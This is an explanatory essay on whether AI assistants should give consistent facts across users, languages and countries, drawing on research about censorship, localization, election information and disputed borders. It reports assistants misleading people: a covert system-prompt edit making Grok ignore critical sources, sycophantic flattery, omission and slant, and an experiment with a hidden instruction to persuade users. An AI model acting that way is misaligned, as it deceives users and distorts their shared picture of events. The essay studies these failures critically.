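# Should AI assistants give the same facts to every user and in every country?

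## What would it mean for assistants to give everyone the same facts?

An AI assistant is a product, such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek, that answers people's questions in conversation. It runs on a language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. People now ask assistants many questions that they once took to a library, a classroom or a search engine.

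Unlike a printed encyclopaedia, which gives every reader the same entry, an assistant composes a new answer each time. The answer can change with the language of the question, what the assistant has stored about the user, and local law. Some variation is necessary because a few facts, such as a voting deadline, depend on where the user lives, but other variation leaves two people with different beliefs about the same event.

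Convergence means giving the same factual content to everyone who asks the same question, whatever the wording, tone or language. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has adopted a version of this aim. Its *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, states that the factual part of an answer to an objective question should not differ with the way the user phrases it. The company's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) applies the same idea to localization, which means adapting an assistant to a country's language, customs and law. It allows localization to affect ChatGPT's language or tone, but not the substance or balance of the facts. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully meet these goals.

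In a fictional example, soldiers fire on protesters in a capital city. The government says 40 people died. Independent counts, which researchers compiled from hospital and burial records, put the toll at about 300 and are the better evidence. Years later, three people ask an assistant how many died. Amina lives in the country where it happened, which legally restricts discussion of the shooting, and she asks in the national language. Boris lives in a neighbouring country that shares the language but has no such law. Clara lives on another continent and asks in English. A full answer would give all three both figures, name who produced each one, and explain why the higher figure has more support.

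ChatGPT has given different death tolls for the same airstrikes depending on the language of the question. In *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) asked GPT-3.5 about 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurds, repeating each question 50 times in each side's language. The death tolls were on average 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic, and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish, with a margin of 11 or 12 percentage points either way. In the attacker's language, the model was also more likely to deny that the airstrike had happened or to describe a different event. GPT-3.5 is now an old model. Steinert and Kazenwadel found the same pattern in its successor, GPT-4, but tested only ten airstrikes from each conflict.

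### Six points at which answers can diverge

Two influences shape the model before anyone uses it, and four more act when a user asks a question.

Training data is the text from which the model learns both language and facts. If most writing in Amina's language repeats the official figure, a question in that language is more likely to produce 40, so Boris may also get 40, although no law in his country requires it. *Same question, different history* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in eleven models that were asked about disputed inventions in twelve languages. The models named the Russian radio pioneer Alexander Popov in 85% of their answers to Russian questions, 37 percentage points more often than in other languages. The paper suggests that the cause may simply be which words occur together in each language's training text.

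Developers then train the model further on the behaviour they want, for example by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. This training could teach the model to give both death tolls when sources conflict, or to decline to answer any question about the protest.

The operator, the company that runs the product, gives the model instructions in every conversation. It does this mainly through the system prompt, which *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) defines as the standing layer of instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. An operator who writes "use official statistics for casualty figures" will probably get a toll of 40. The operator need not be the company that made the model. OpenAI lets outside developers add their own instructions, so two apps built on the same model could give Clara different tolls.

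A single line in a system prompt can change the facts an assistant gives. In February 2025 an employee of xAI, which makes the assistant Grok, added an instruction to ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said that the employee had not asked anyone for confirmation. Users spotted the line because xAI lets them see Grok's system prompts. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) notes that most providers keep theirs confidential, and *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) describes how several parties can alter a system prompt at any time without the user seeing it. An instruction can also affect topics its author didn't intend. When Grok questioned the established record of the Holocaust in May 2025, The Decoder (2025) suggested that this was possibly a side effect of an instruction to be sceptical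 of "mainstream narratives". Such instructions do not seem to be typical. In the 407 leaked or reconstructed prompts behind *Configuration, Not Conscience*, most of the text concerns how to carry out tasks, and much less of it concerns values or refusals.

User memory holds what the assistant has kept from earlier conversations or what users have entered about themselves. If it records that Amina admires her government, the assistant might give the figure of 40 first or leave out the higher figure to please her. This would be personalization, which means adapting answers to a user based on stated preferences, stored memory or inferred traits. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that an assistant may pick up a preferred tone from context, but should depart from its default of truthfulness only when explicitly instructed to.

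When an assistant searches the internet, it adds the pages it finds to the model's input. A search in Amina's language may return state news reports that give a figure of 40, while a search in English returns a human rights report that gives 300. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) tested this with questions about disputed territories and found that a model's answers differed more across languages when it was given state media aimed at foreign audiences. They differed most when each question drew only on outlets from the country associated with its language, such as Russian outlets for a question in Russian.

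Output filters are separate programs that check the question or the drafted answer against the provider's rules and can block or replace the answer. In Amina's country, a filter might react to the name of the square and show a fixed message instead of any number. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) look for such filters by checking whether clearly different questions receive word-for-word identical replies. They assume that a refusal the model writes itself comes from its later training. Such a refusal may appear on one attempt and not on the next.

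Amina sees none of this. If she reads "40", the number could have come from any of the first five points, and a filter could have removed a sentence about the 300. A careful newspaper reader can weigh the paper's reputation, but Steinert and Kazenwadel point out that people are less likely to understand the source of a model's bias. Researchers have similar trouble, and Noels and colleagues write that it is often impossible to tell whether anyone intended an omission.

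### Five kinds of difference

The table compares five possible answers with the full answer, which gives both figures and explains where they come from.

| Kind of difference | What Amina might read | Does the factual content change? |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | "Forty people died." | Yes |
| Omission | "The government put the death toll at 40." | Yes, although the sentence is true |
| Refusal | "I can't discuss this event." | Yes, because she receives no figure |
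| Change of emphasis | "The government counted 40 dead. Some groups claim that it was nearer 300." | Only if it misrepresents the evidence |
| Change of tone or reading level | "Soldiers shot at the crowd. The government says 40 people died. Researchers who checked hospital and burial records counted about 300, and their count is more reliable." | No |

False statements and refusals are the easiest to recognise from outside. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in two rounds of testing in 2023 and 2025. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese model BaiChuan refused about 60% of the questions, while OpenAI's GPT-4o refused none. About 22% of the answers from DeepSeek, another Chinese model, were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for models from outside China. One Chinese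 model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. Pan and Xu's category of inaccuracy is broader than the false statement category in the table because it includes answers that avoid the key point without saying anything untrue.

An omission is harder for a user to notice, because every sentence in the answer may be correct. It was also the more common problem in the study of disputed inventions. Only 4.6% of the 75,896 answers that Guey and colleagues analysed presented one inventor as settled fact, and the rest acknowledged a rival or a dispute. Changing the language mostly changed who was mentioned. OpenAI calls it "lying by omission" to deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding. When a straight answer would reveal confidential information, the company prefers a refusal to a lie of omission,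 and a lie of omission to an outright false statement. This order makes some sense in other cases too. After a refusal, Amina at least knows that something is missing and can look elsewhere. She still does not have the toll, though, and OpenAI does not accept refusal as a way around sensitive history. Its examples of bad answers to a question about Tiananmen Square, where Chinese forces killed protesters in 1989, include a plain refusal and a description of the square's parades and monuments that omits the killings.

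Emphasis is the difficult case. An answer can contain both figures and still lead the reader towards one of them through order, length or a word such as "claim". Such an answer is slanted, meaning that it presents someone or something more or less favourably, even if every statement in it is true. Steinert and Kazenwadel found that GPT-3.5 mentioned killed children six times more often in Arabic than in Hebrew, and used the word "terrorist" more than six times as often in Hebrew. A reasonable test is whether the wording changes how well supported each claim appears to be. The strength of the evidence for 300 is itself a fact, and an answer that presents the two tolls as equally credible gets that fact wrong.

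Users can push an assistant into this error without meaning to. *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (2026) reports that most model configurations mishandled documented atrocities in 13% to 20% of cases. When the user added a phrase such as "give me both sides", the failure rate rose to between 87% and 100% in the five most affected configurations. In one test, a user asked Grok 4 to rewrite a summary of the Srebrenica genocide to present the genocide as an open question among scholars.

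Studies of AI answers often measure only one kind of difference between answers. Some measure slant, such as how warmly an assistant describes a government, and others count refusals. Neither kind of result shows that a user received a wrong number.

### Agreement and accuracy

"The same facts for everyone" can mean two things. One assistant may give all its users the same answer, so that Amina, Boris and Clara get the same toll. Or different companies' assistants may give the same answer as each other. If one company's assistant tells all its users 40 and a competitor's tells all its users 300, two neighbours with different apps will still disagree about what happened.

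A model can answer consistently across languages and still differ widely from other models. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked eight models to vote on Swiss ballot proposals in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes, Grok on 83.3%, and Mistral on only 50%. But in German, Grok voted yes on just 6% of the proposals, while GPT-5.4 voted yes on 48%. Votes are opinions, so these figures do not measure factual disagreement. On factual questions about Chinese politics, Pan and Xu found that refusal rates differed much more between Chinese and non-Chinese models than between Chinese and English questions put to the same model. A person can therefore want each assistant to treat all its users alike and also want assistants to differ from one another.

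Answers can agree without being true. Consistency is a measure of how much answers to equivalent questions agree, while accuracy is how true they are. An assistant that gives everyone the same wrong number is perfectly consistent but inaccurate.

High accuracy guarantees some consistency, but consistency does not guarantee accuracy. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) points out that a perfectly accurate model is necessarily consistent, at least where a question has a single correct answer. The same holds in weaker form for imperfect models. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly in each of two languages, it must be right in both on at least 80% of them, because the errors can affect at most 20%. An improvement in consistency may therefore be only a by-product of better accuracy, or may come from repeating the same mistake more reliably.

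*Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) measures consistency in a way that gives a model no credit for making the same mistake in two languages. It defines consistency as 1 − P(other language wrong | English right), which is the share of claims judged correctly in English that the model also judges correctly in another language. If a model judges 80 claims correctly in English and 60 of those correctly in the other language, it scores 75%. Because the measure starts from English, it ignores claims the model judges correctly only in the other language.

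Suppose Amina and Clara ask about the protest. Amina reads "the government says 40" and Clara reads "independent counts are about 300". Both answers are accurate, but they give the women different facts. Accurate answers give everyone the same facts only if they are also complete, meaning that they leave out nothing that would change the reader's conclusion. A difference between two answers also doesn't show which one is closer to the truth. For the airstrikes that Steinert and Kazenwadel could trace in Arabic news reports, GPT-3.5's death tolls were too high in both Arabic and Hebrew.

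### The question and the main positions

The debate is over when the answer to a factual question may differ between people or countries, and what an assistant should do when personalization or the law conflicts with a true answer. OpenAI says that the facts should stay the same everywhere, and that ChatGPT should tell users when the law has forced it to leave something out. Shared facts are appealing partly because they can become common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows that everyone else knows them too. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes the promise of personalized assistants that find the gaps in what a person knows and help them learn to check information. Many governments want assistants that follow national law and values, and China's 2023 rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". Others distrust uniformity because one shared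 answer could spread a mistaken or partial account to everyone. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) suggests that full neutrality may be impossible, and points to a tradition in political philosophy that prefers open competition between viewpoints. Noels and colleagues likewise call for publicly available models that differ in ideology and geography.

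## Why does it matter whether people share facts?

People can disagree about how a country should respond to a shooting and argue usefully, as long as they roughly agree on what happened. The political theorist Hannah Arendt argued in her essay "Truth and Politics" (1967) that opinions can differ widely and remain legitimate if they respect the facts, and that "freedom of opinion is a farce unless factual information is guaranteed". Suppose Amina wants the officers who ordered the shooting to stand trial, while her neighbour Dana thinks an amnesty would keep the peace. If both accept that about 300 people died, each can ask whether the other's proposal is an adequate response. If Dana believes 40 people died, they are in effect discussing different events, and they may not notice.

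Arendt thought facts were more fragile than mathematical truths. If every geometry textbook disappeared, somebody might work out the theorems again, but nobody can deduce a death toll once the witnesses are dead and the records are gone. She also observed that a public can know a fact and still treat it as a secret, because nobody discusses it openly. She was defending facts against organised lying by governments, and she looked to courts, universities and the press to protect them, because these stand at some distance from political power. Her essay doesn't imply that everyone should get their facts from one source.

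### Shared facts and acting together

A fact that people know only privately may be of little use to them if they want to act together. Suppose Amina and Dana are each deciding whether to attend a banned memorial on the anniversary of the shooting. If both go, each gains 4, in a unit that covers everything they care about. If only one goes, the police arrest her and she loses 6. Staying home is worth 0. If p is the probability that the other woman goes, the average value of going is:

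4p − 6(1 − p) = 10p − 6

This is above zero only if p is greater than 0.6.

Now suppose that everyone who has learned the higher death toll cares enough to consider going, and nobody else does. If Amina knows that 80% of people are informed, going is worth 2 to her on average. If she knows that only 50% are, going loses her 1 on average, so she stays home even though she knows the truth. Every other informed person makes the same calculation, so a fall in the informed share from 80% to 50% cuts attendance from 80% to zero.

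Even 80% may not be enough, because Dana is making the same calculation. If Dana wrongly believes that only half the people are informed, she will stay home. If Amina knows that Dana believes this, Amina will stay home too, even though she has the right figure. The plan also fails if Dana has the right figure but Amina thinks Dana doesn't. In each case both women know the death toll, but doubt about what the other knows or expects stops them.

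Common knowledge removes such doubts about who knows what. The mathematician Robert Aumann formally defined it in "Agreeing to Disagree" (1976). His definition starts with a list of every situation that either woman, given what she actually knows, cannot rule out. The list then expands to include every situation that either woman could not rule out if one of the listed situations were the actual one, until there is nothing new to add. A fact is common knowledge if it is true in every situation on the final list.

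Suppose both women have privately read convincing evidence that 300 people died. Amina cannot rule out that Dana saw only the official figure of 40. If Dana had seen only that figure, she could not rule out that it was correct. The list therefore includes a situation in which 40 people died, so the higher toll is not common knowledge, even though both women know it.

Nobody can check an endless chain of "she knows that I know" in her head. The philosopher David Lewis addressed this problem in *Convention* (1969), a book about customs such as driving on the left, which each person follows because she expects everyone else to. He argued that people can infer the chain from something they all plainly witness. *An agent-based model of the formation and evolution of common ground* (Ye, Jung and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who sit together as a dark cloud approaches. Both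 see the cloud, can tell that the other sees it, and take it as a sign of rain. A public announcement, such as an electoral commission declaring the winner of an election, can do the same for a whole country.

Michael Chwe, a political scientist, applied the idea to public rituals in *Rational Ritual* (2001). People at a coronation or a parade take in a message and also see the rest of the crowd taking it in. Chwe argued that some television advertising works in a similar way. Apple introduced the Macintosh computer during the 1984 Super Bowl, whose viewers knew that millions of others had seen the same advertisement. That mattered because a new type of computer is a better purchase if many other people buy it too. Chwe found that companies selling such products tended to pay more per viewer to advertise on the most popular programmes.

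### Can private chats create common knowledge?

If Amina and Dana each ask an assistant on their own phones and it tells both of them that about 300 people died, the figure is shared knowledge, but neither woman can see from her screen what the other has read. By contrast, anyone who reads a headline on a news-stand can see that other people pass it too.

Amina has to estimate both whether Dana asked about the shooting and whether Dana got the same answer. Suppose she thinks there is a 75% chance that Dana asked. If Amina is sure that the assistant gives everyone the same toll, p is 0.75 and going to the memorial is worth 1.5. If she suspects a 30% chance that it gave Dana the official figure, p falls to 0.75 × 0.7, or 0.525, and going is worth −0.75. Amina then stays home even if Dana received the same answer, because she cannot know that Dana did.

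Convergence therefore helps people coordinate only if they know about it. A published commitment, such as OpenAI's rule that the wording of a question should not change the facts in the answer, could give people some of that confidence. For this to work, Amina must have heard of the rule, believe that the company follows it, and expect Dana to believe this too. If they use different assistants, she must also expect the two products to agree. She still would not know from the rule whether Dana had asked. If fewer than 60% of people have asked, and people have no other source, nobody will go to the memorial, even if every answer is the same.

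People can also turn private answers into common ground by talking to each other. Ye and colleagues simulated this with agents that pass competing pieces of information to their neighbours and watch for a response. The more versions there were to choose from, the more likely the population was to split into clusters that each took something different for granted. When there were many versions and agents treated silence as acceptance, there was almost no common ground. If people behave similarly, an assistant that gave everyone one version would make it easier for them to reach common ground by talking. But these are abstract agents, and the model tracks what they think others know, whether or not it is true, so a false death toll could coordinate people just as well as a correct one.

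Some assistants answer in public. On the social network X, a user can tag Grok under a post and ask whether it is true, and both sides of an argument can read the reply in the thread. This is closer to a public announcement, although *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites research showing that Grok's replies often reach only small audiences.

Wack and Warren compared Grok with Community Notes, a system in which X users write corrections that appear directly beneath a post if other users rate them as helpful. In a sample of 29,294 posts that users asked Grok to check in January and February 2026, only 3.3% had a displayed note. Grok answered more than 30,000 queries about the same posts, typically within about a minute. When a note was displayed, it typically appeared about seven hours after the first question to Grok.

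Grok can also confirm an accurate post that people doubt. Community Notes cannot do this publicly because X displays only notes marking a post as misleading. Of the posts that Grok rated either true or false, it rated 51.4% true. Confirming accurate posts could help neighbours share facts when one of them wrongly rejects something, but only if Grok's verdicts are right. Wack and Warren checked these mainly by comparing them with verdicts from another AI system, Perplexity, which matched about 80% to 84% of the time.

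Grok's speed may weaken Community Notes, the more public system. Indicator, a publication about online deception, describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou that used Community Notes activity in the three months before Grok's launch on X to project activity in the three months after. Requests for notes, notes written and ratings all fell below the projection. If Grok caused the drop, some readers may have lost corrections that everyone could see beneath a post.

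### Do assistants pull people towards the same answers?

Several writers argue that assistants could reverse the fragmentation that many people blame on social media. The journalist Dylan Matthews argues in *Pro-social media* that the printing press and social media made people's views of reality diverge, while American network television made them more alike. In the mid-1960s, 90% of televisions in use at dinner time were showing one of three network newscasts. Matthews expects assistants to resemble television, because their makers train them on very similar text and most people ask questions without giving much context.

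Matthews's main example is the reaction on X after an immigration agent shot and killed a driver, Renee Good, in Minneapolis. Users asked Grok whether she had been trying to run the agent over. Grok said she had not, which displeased many conservatives, and Matthews reports that Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers. He acknowledges that the consensus of the television era was narrow, and that CBS dismissed a reporter in 1961 for "editorializing" in favour of civil rights protesters. His biggest doubt about his theory is sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to tell users what they want to hear.

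The philosopher Dan Williams argues in *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* (2026) that social media moved influence from experts to the general public, and that language models "shift influence back towards expert opinion" (quoted in Roper, 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*). Like Matthews, he predicts that people's beliefs will move closer together, but he adds that they will move towards what experts believe.

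The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* adds an economic reason. Only the largest companies and states can afford to train a leading model, and those companies rely on overlapping data and on researchers who move between them. People may also be consulting fewer sources. In a March 2025 Pew Research Center study cited in the article, Google users were half as likely to click on a link when an AI summary appeared above the results. The article concedes that a user can get an assistant to argue for almost any position, and that a shared picture of reality may be false.

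These are mostly arguments for why convergence should happen, and the largest study of assistants as fact-checkers gives them mixed support. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected English-language requests to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. The February 2026 version of the paper includes 1,671,841 requests, while Wack and Warren cite 1,555,275 from a September revision. In the February version, fact-checking made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots.

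When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one rated the post true and the other rated it false, and in the remaining third or so they disagreed more mildly. That is much less agreement than you would expect from Matthews's argument, although X users may tend to send both bots the posts that are hardest to judge. The figures compare two companies' products, so they do not show whether Grok gives a Democrat and a Republican the same verdict.

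Agreement with professional fact-checkers was similar. In a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings matched those of the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's matched 57.7%, while the fact-checkers matched each other 64% of the time. The gap was smaller in the September revision, which used 188 posts. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. The bots therefore agreed with the fact-checkers about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other, though agreement on this kind of material was fairly low overall.

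In the Financial Times in March 2026, John Burn-Murdoch's article *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* reported stronger convergence. He found that all the chatbots he tested nudged people away from extreme positions, Grok towards the centre-right and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek towards the centre-left. The chatbots almost never agreed with conspiracy theories about rigged elections or about vaccines and autism. Belief in these theories is more common among people who post on social media than in the general population.

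The people in this analysis were simulated. According to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, Burn-Murdoch took 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, and had each chatbot discuss each topic several times with another language model playing a user. Half of the simulated users had personas based on real Americans' beliefs, and the rest had no political background.

James Rosen-Birch, writing in UnHerd (2026), objected to the next step, in which Burn-Murdoch estimated where a user ended up by averaging the user's starting position (weighted 80%) and the chatbot's reply (weighted 20%). Suppose two users start at 8 and −8 on a scale from −10 to 10, and the chatbot's reply to both sits at 1. The formula moves them to 6.6 and −6.2, so the gap shrinks from 16 to 12.8. No one has changed their mind in this calculation, and the size of the shift depends on the chosen weight.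 Rosen-Birch adds that the study Burn-Murdoch cited for this weight tested chatbots that had been instructed to persuade people.

However, the formula does not guarantee convergence. If the chatbot flattered both users by replying at 8 and −8, the gap between them would stay at 16. Burn-Murdoch reports that the moderating pull remained on average even when the chatbots knew the user's politics. His analysis is reasonable evidence about what chatbots say to people with different views, but weak evidence about how far those people would move. Most of it concerns opinions on policy, and the result on conspiracy theories bears most directly on facts.

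Any convergence that exists now may not last. William Brady and Eli Finkel, who study political polarisation, note in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse* that OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. Based on the history of social media, they predict that advertising will reward whatever keeps people chatting, and flattery may do that better than correction. Whether assistants already pander to users' inferred politics is a separate question.

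### How far do answers move beliefs?

People can read the same answer without believing it. The best evidence on everyday political influence comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built a chatbot platform similar to ChatGPT, recruited registered voters in three American states, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups.

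For eight weeks, one group used an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an ordinary assistant. At the end, one of those two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

| Shift towards the view the chatbot argued for | Eight weeks of covert argument | One openly persuasive conversation |
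|---|---|---|
| Attitude index, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Same index, on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Position on a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The 1-point shift is statistically indistinguishable from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7. The interval for the 21-point shift runs from 16.9 to 24.9.

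Part of the explanation is that the covert argument seldom came up. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added news stories and conversation starters to create more openings. But even among people who did receive the argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. People whose earlier chats suggested more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations, but their views moved no further. Velez and colleagues suggest that a passing remark persuades much less than a sustained discussion. The covert mentions came to about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

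The experiment tested one policy that few Americans feel strongly about, and the researchers deliberately kept the instruction mild. A more forceful instruction might have changed people's views more, but it would have been easier to notice. Even the mild one made users somewhat more likely to call the assistant biased and less willing to keep using it.

Someone who asks how many people died in a shooting has raised the subject herself and wants an answer, so her case is closer to the open conversation than to the covert one. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average. Those chatbots were meant to change people's minds, while an ordinary assistant may only report a figure, but ordinary use can also teach people something. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively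 as self-directed internet search* (2025) found that people who researched political topics with a chatbot learned about as much as those who used a search engine. But in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) found that fact-checks from an earlier model could make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones.

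The total effect also depends on how often people ask. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. About 0.5% of those conversations concerned elections or voting, and about 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues. An assistant could give everyone the same accurate answer and still have little effect on what most people believe about politics, because few of them ask.

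People also judge an answer by who gives it. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that reading an AI fact-check made beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. But when participants knew it came from Grok, their response depended on their party. Naming Perplexity had no such effect. On X, people who ask Grok for fact-checks are much more likely to be Republicans, and those who ask Perplexity are more likely to be Democrats. Two neighbours who use different assistants could therefore read the same verdict and still each doubt that the other would accept it.

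## Which answers should differ by person or place?

An assistant can give everyone the same facts and still give people different answers. The correct answer to "When do I have to register to vote?" is different in Ohio and Michigan, so an assistant that gave residents of both states the same date would mislead some of them. But the correct answer to "How many people died in the square?" doesn't depend on where the person asking lives. The table sorts questions by what makes an answer correct, which also determines how much answers may differ.

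| Kind of question | Example | What makes an answer correct | What may differ between users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place-dependent fact | When do I have to register to vote? | The law of one place on one date | The answer, if they are asking about different places |
| Name | What is the sea between Florida and Mexico called? | Official decisions and common usage | Which name comes first |
| Status of a territory | Who owns Kashmir? | Who governs it, who claims it and who recognises the claims | Wording only |
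| Disputed quantity | How many people died? | The evidence so far, and what counts as a death | Nothing, if they ask on the same day |
| Settled finding | Do vaccines cause autism? | The evidence | Detail and reading level |
| Value | Should the officers stand trial? | Partly facts, partly what a person cares about | The conclusion, but not the facts behind it |

### When the place is part of the question

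Ohio closes voter registration 30 days before an election, while Michigan lets residents register in person up to and including election day. "I can still register" may therefore be true when one person says it and false when another does. In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine contrasted sentences like this with "eternal sentences", which stay true or stay false no matter who says them or when. Adding the missing details turns the first kind into the second. "What is the last day to register in Ohio for the general election of November 2026?" has a single answer, and Clara should get the same answer on her continent as an Ohioan gets at home. Place-dependent facts are therefore not an exception to convergence, because people in different states who type the same short question are asking about different deadlines.

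One way to check whether a fact depends on place is to write the reader's location into the question, swap it for another, and see whether the correct answer changes. The registration deadline changes when "Ohio" becomes "Michigan", but the number of people who died in Amina's capital is the same for a reader in any country.

Amina's government cannot settle the death toll by law as Ohio sets its registration deadline, though it might claim to. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), the philosopher John Searle distinguishes institutional facts, which depend on human institutions, from brute facts, which do not. A registration deadline exists only because an institution set it, so the institution's decision makes the date correct. The number of people who died is a brute fact, and a ministry's decision does not change it. The law can make 40 the official toll, and an assistant should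 tell Clara as readily as Amina that this is the official figure.

Drinking ages are institutional facts too, and the one that applies depends on where the user is at the time. A 19-year-old American on holiday in Paris can legally buy wine, although she could not at home. If an assistant relies on the country where she opened her account, it will give her the wrong rule. But an American living in Paris votes in American elections under the rules of a state she may have left years ago. An assistant that doesn't know which place matters can ask. It can also name the place in its answer ("in Ohio, the deadline is..."), so that a user who meant another place notices the mistake.

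Only some answers about a drug should depend on the user's country. Doctors in Germany prescribe the painkiller metamizole, but the United States withdrew its approval in the 1970s because the drug can, rarely, cause a dangerous loss of white blood cells. An assistant should give different answers in the two countries about whether a doctor can prescribe metamizole, but the same answer about whether it can damage the blood, because the regulators agreed that the risk exists and disagreed only about whether it was acceptable. A German patient who hears only that the drug is approved won't learn of a risk that an American would probably hear about first. The same distinction applies to vaccine schedules, which vary between countries that rely on much of the same research.

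### How often assistants get voting rules wrong

The American midterm elections of November 2026 let researchers test, on a large scale, how assistants handle facts that depend on place. States United's *AI and Elections* notes that registration deadlines, polling places and postal voting procedures vary between states, counties and precincts, and can change with every election. An assistant that gives information for the wrong state or year can keep someone from voting.

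Innovating for the Public Good, an American nonprofit, commissioned the largest test. The researchers took common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and put them, word for word, to seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. By late October they had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races and the rules for voting. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics in an October sample were inaccurate or out of date. The researchers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter into, for example, missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day.

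Accuracy depended more on the product than on the question. Claude's answers about voting were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one time in four and ChatGPT's one time in ten. Anthropic, which makes Claude, told NPR that part of the test ran through its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive, but the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the web. Two neighbours in the same precinct could therefore get different deadlines because they used different apps.

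Voting questions failed more often in Spanish than in English, a difference that no election law can justify. The correct deadline in Nevada, for example, is the same in both languages. The researchers asked some of the questions in Spanish in Arizona, Nevada and Texas, and Gardner reports that 32% of these ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

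These figures don't show how many mistakes came from a failure to localize, because an answer can also be out of date or wrong everywhere. Some errors clearly did. In an earlier test that Fortune (2024) describes, four of five chatbots said that Nevadans could not register in the last weeks before an election, although Nevada has allowed registration on election day since 2019. Many other states have an early cut-off, so the chatbots may have treated a common rule as a national one. By contrast, ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) records two answers in which the model Muse Spark gave the wrong date for election day, which is the same in every state.

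An answer can also fail because it gives only national information. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that about 12% of answers to its general questions in English were inaccurate or outdated, and a further 16% were correct but left out something a voter would need, such as a key deadline or the accepted ways to prove identity. For The Washington Post's *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) asked six chatbots for guides to the races at an address in every American county. The chatbots failed to name the address's congressional district 48% of the time. For a Missouri address, ChatGPT also listed a Senate race that was not taking place. Many of the errors came from websites that seemed to be partly AI-generated, so an assistant can search for the right place and still repeat errors from a bad local source.

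### Names and borders

In January 2025 President Trump ordered the American government to call the Gulf of Mexico the "Gulf of America". Google then changed its maps so that users in the United States saw the new name, users in Mexico saw the old one and most other people saw both. Only the name differed between the three versions, and neither name is false if readers know what it refers to. An assistant can reasonably lead with the name its user is likely to know. It should give both if one name might confuse the reader, or if the user is asking about the name itself. It can then tell Americans and Mexicans alike that the United States government has used "Gulf of America" since 2025, while Mexico and most of the world use "Gulf of Mexico".

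Borders are harder, because anyone who draws one on a map is taking a position on who governs the land. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Google showed Russian users a solid international border between Crimea and the rest of Ukraine. Ukrainian users saw no international border there, and most others saw a dotted line. In 2020 Greg Bensinger reported in The Washington Post that Google's maps showed Kashmir as fully Indian to people in India, and as disputed to people elsewhere. Gary Soeller and colleagues built a system called MapWatch (2016) to find such differences. It repeatedly downloaded the maps that Google and Microsoft's Bing showed to users in different countries, and paid online workers picked out borders that did not match. The system also detected a change to one border while Google was still making it.

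Map companies have some excuse for showing different borders in different countries. In India it is a crime to publish a map that departs from the government's version of the national borders, and a driver who wants directions to a shop does not need the history of a territorial dispute. But this practice gives the least information to the people closest to the dispute. A user in Brazil sees a dotted line and learns that the border is contested, while a user in Delhi sees a solid line and no sign that anyone else sees a different one. Each side can easily come to think that the rest of the world accepts its map.

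Showing everyone the same border would not be enough, because that border could be wrong. In 2010 a Nicaraguan commander, Edén Pastora, cited Google Maps to defend stationing troops on land that Costa Rica also claimed. Google admitted that its border was off by up to 2.7 kilometres. The International Court of Justice later ruled that the land belonged to Costa Rica.

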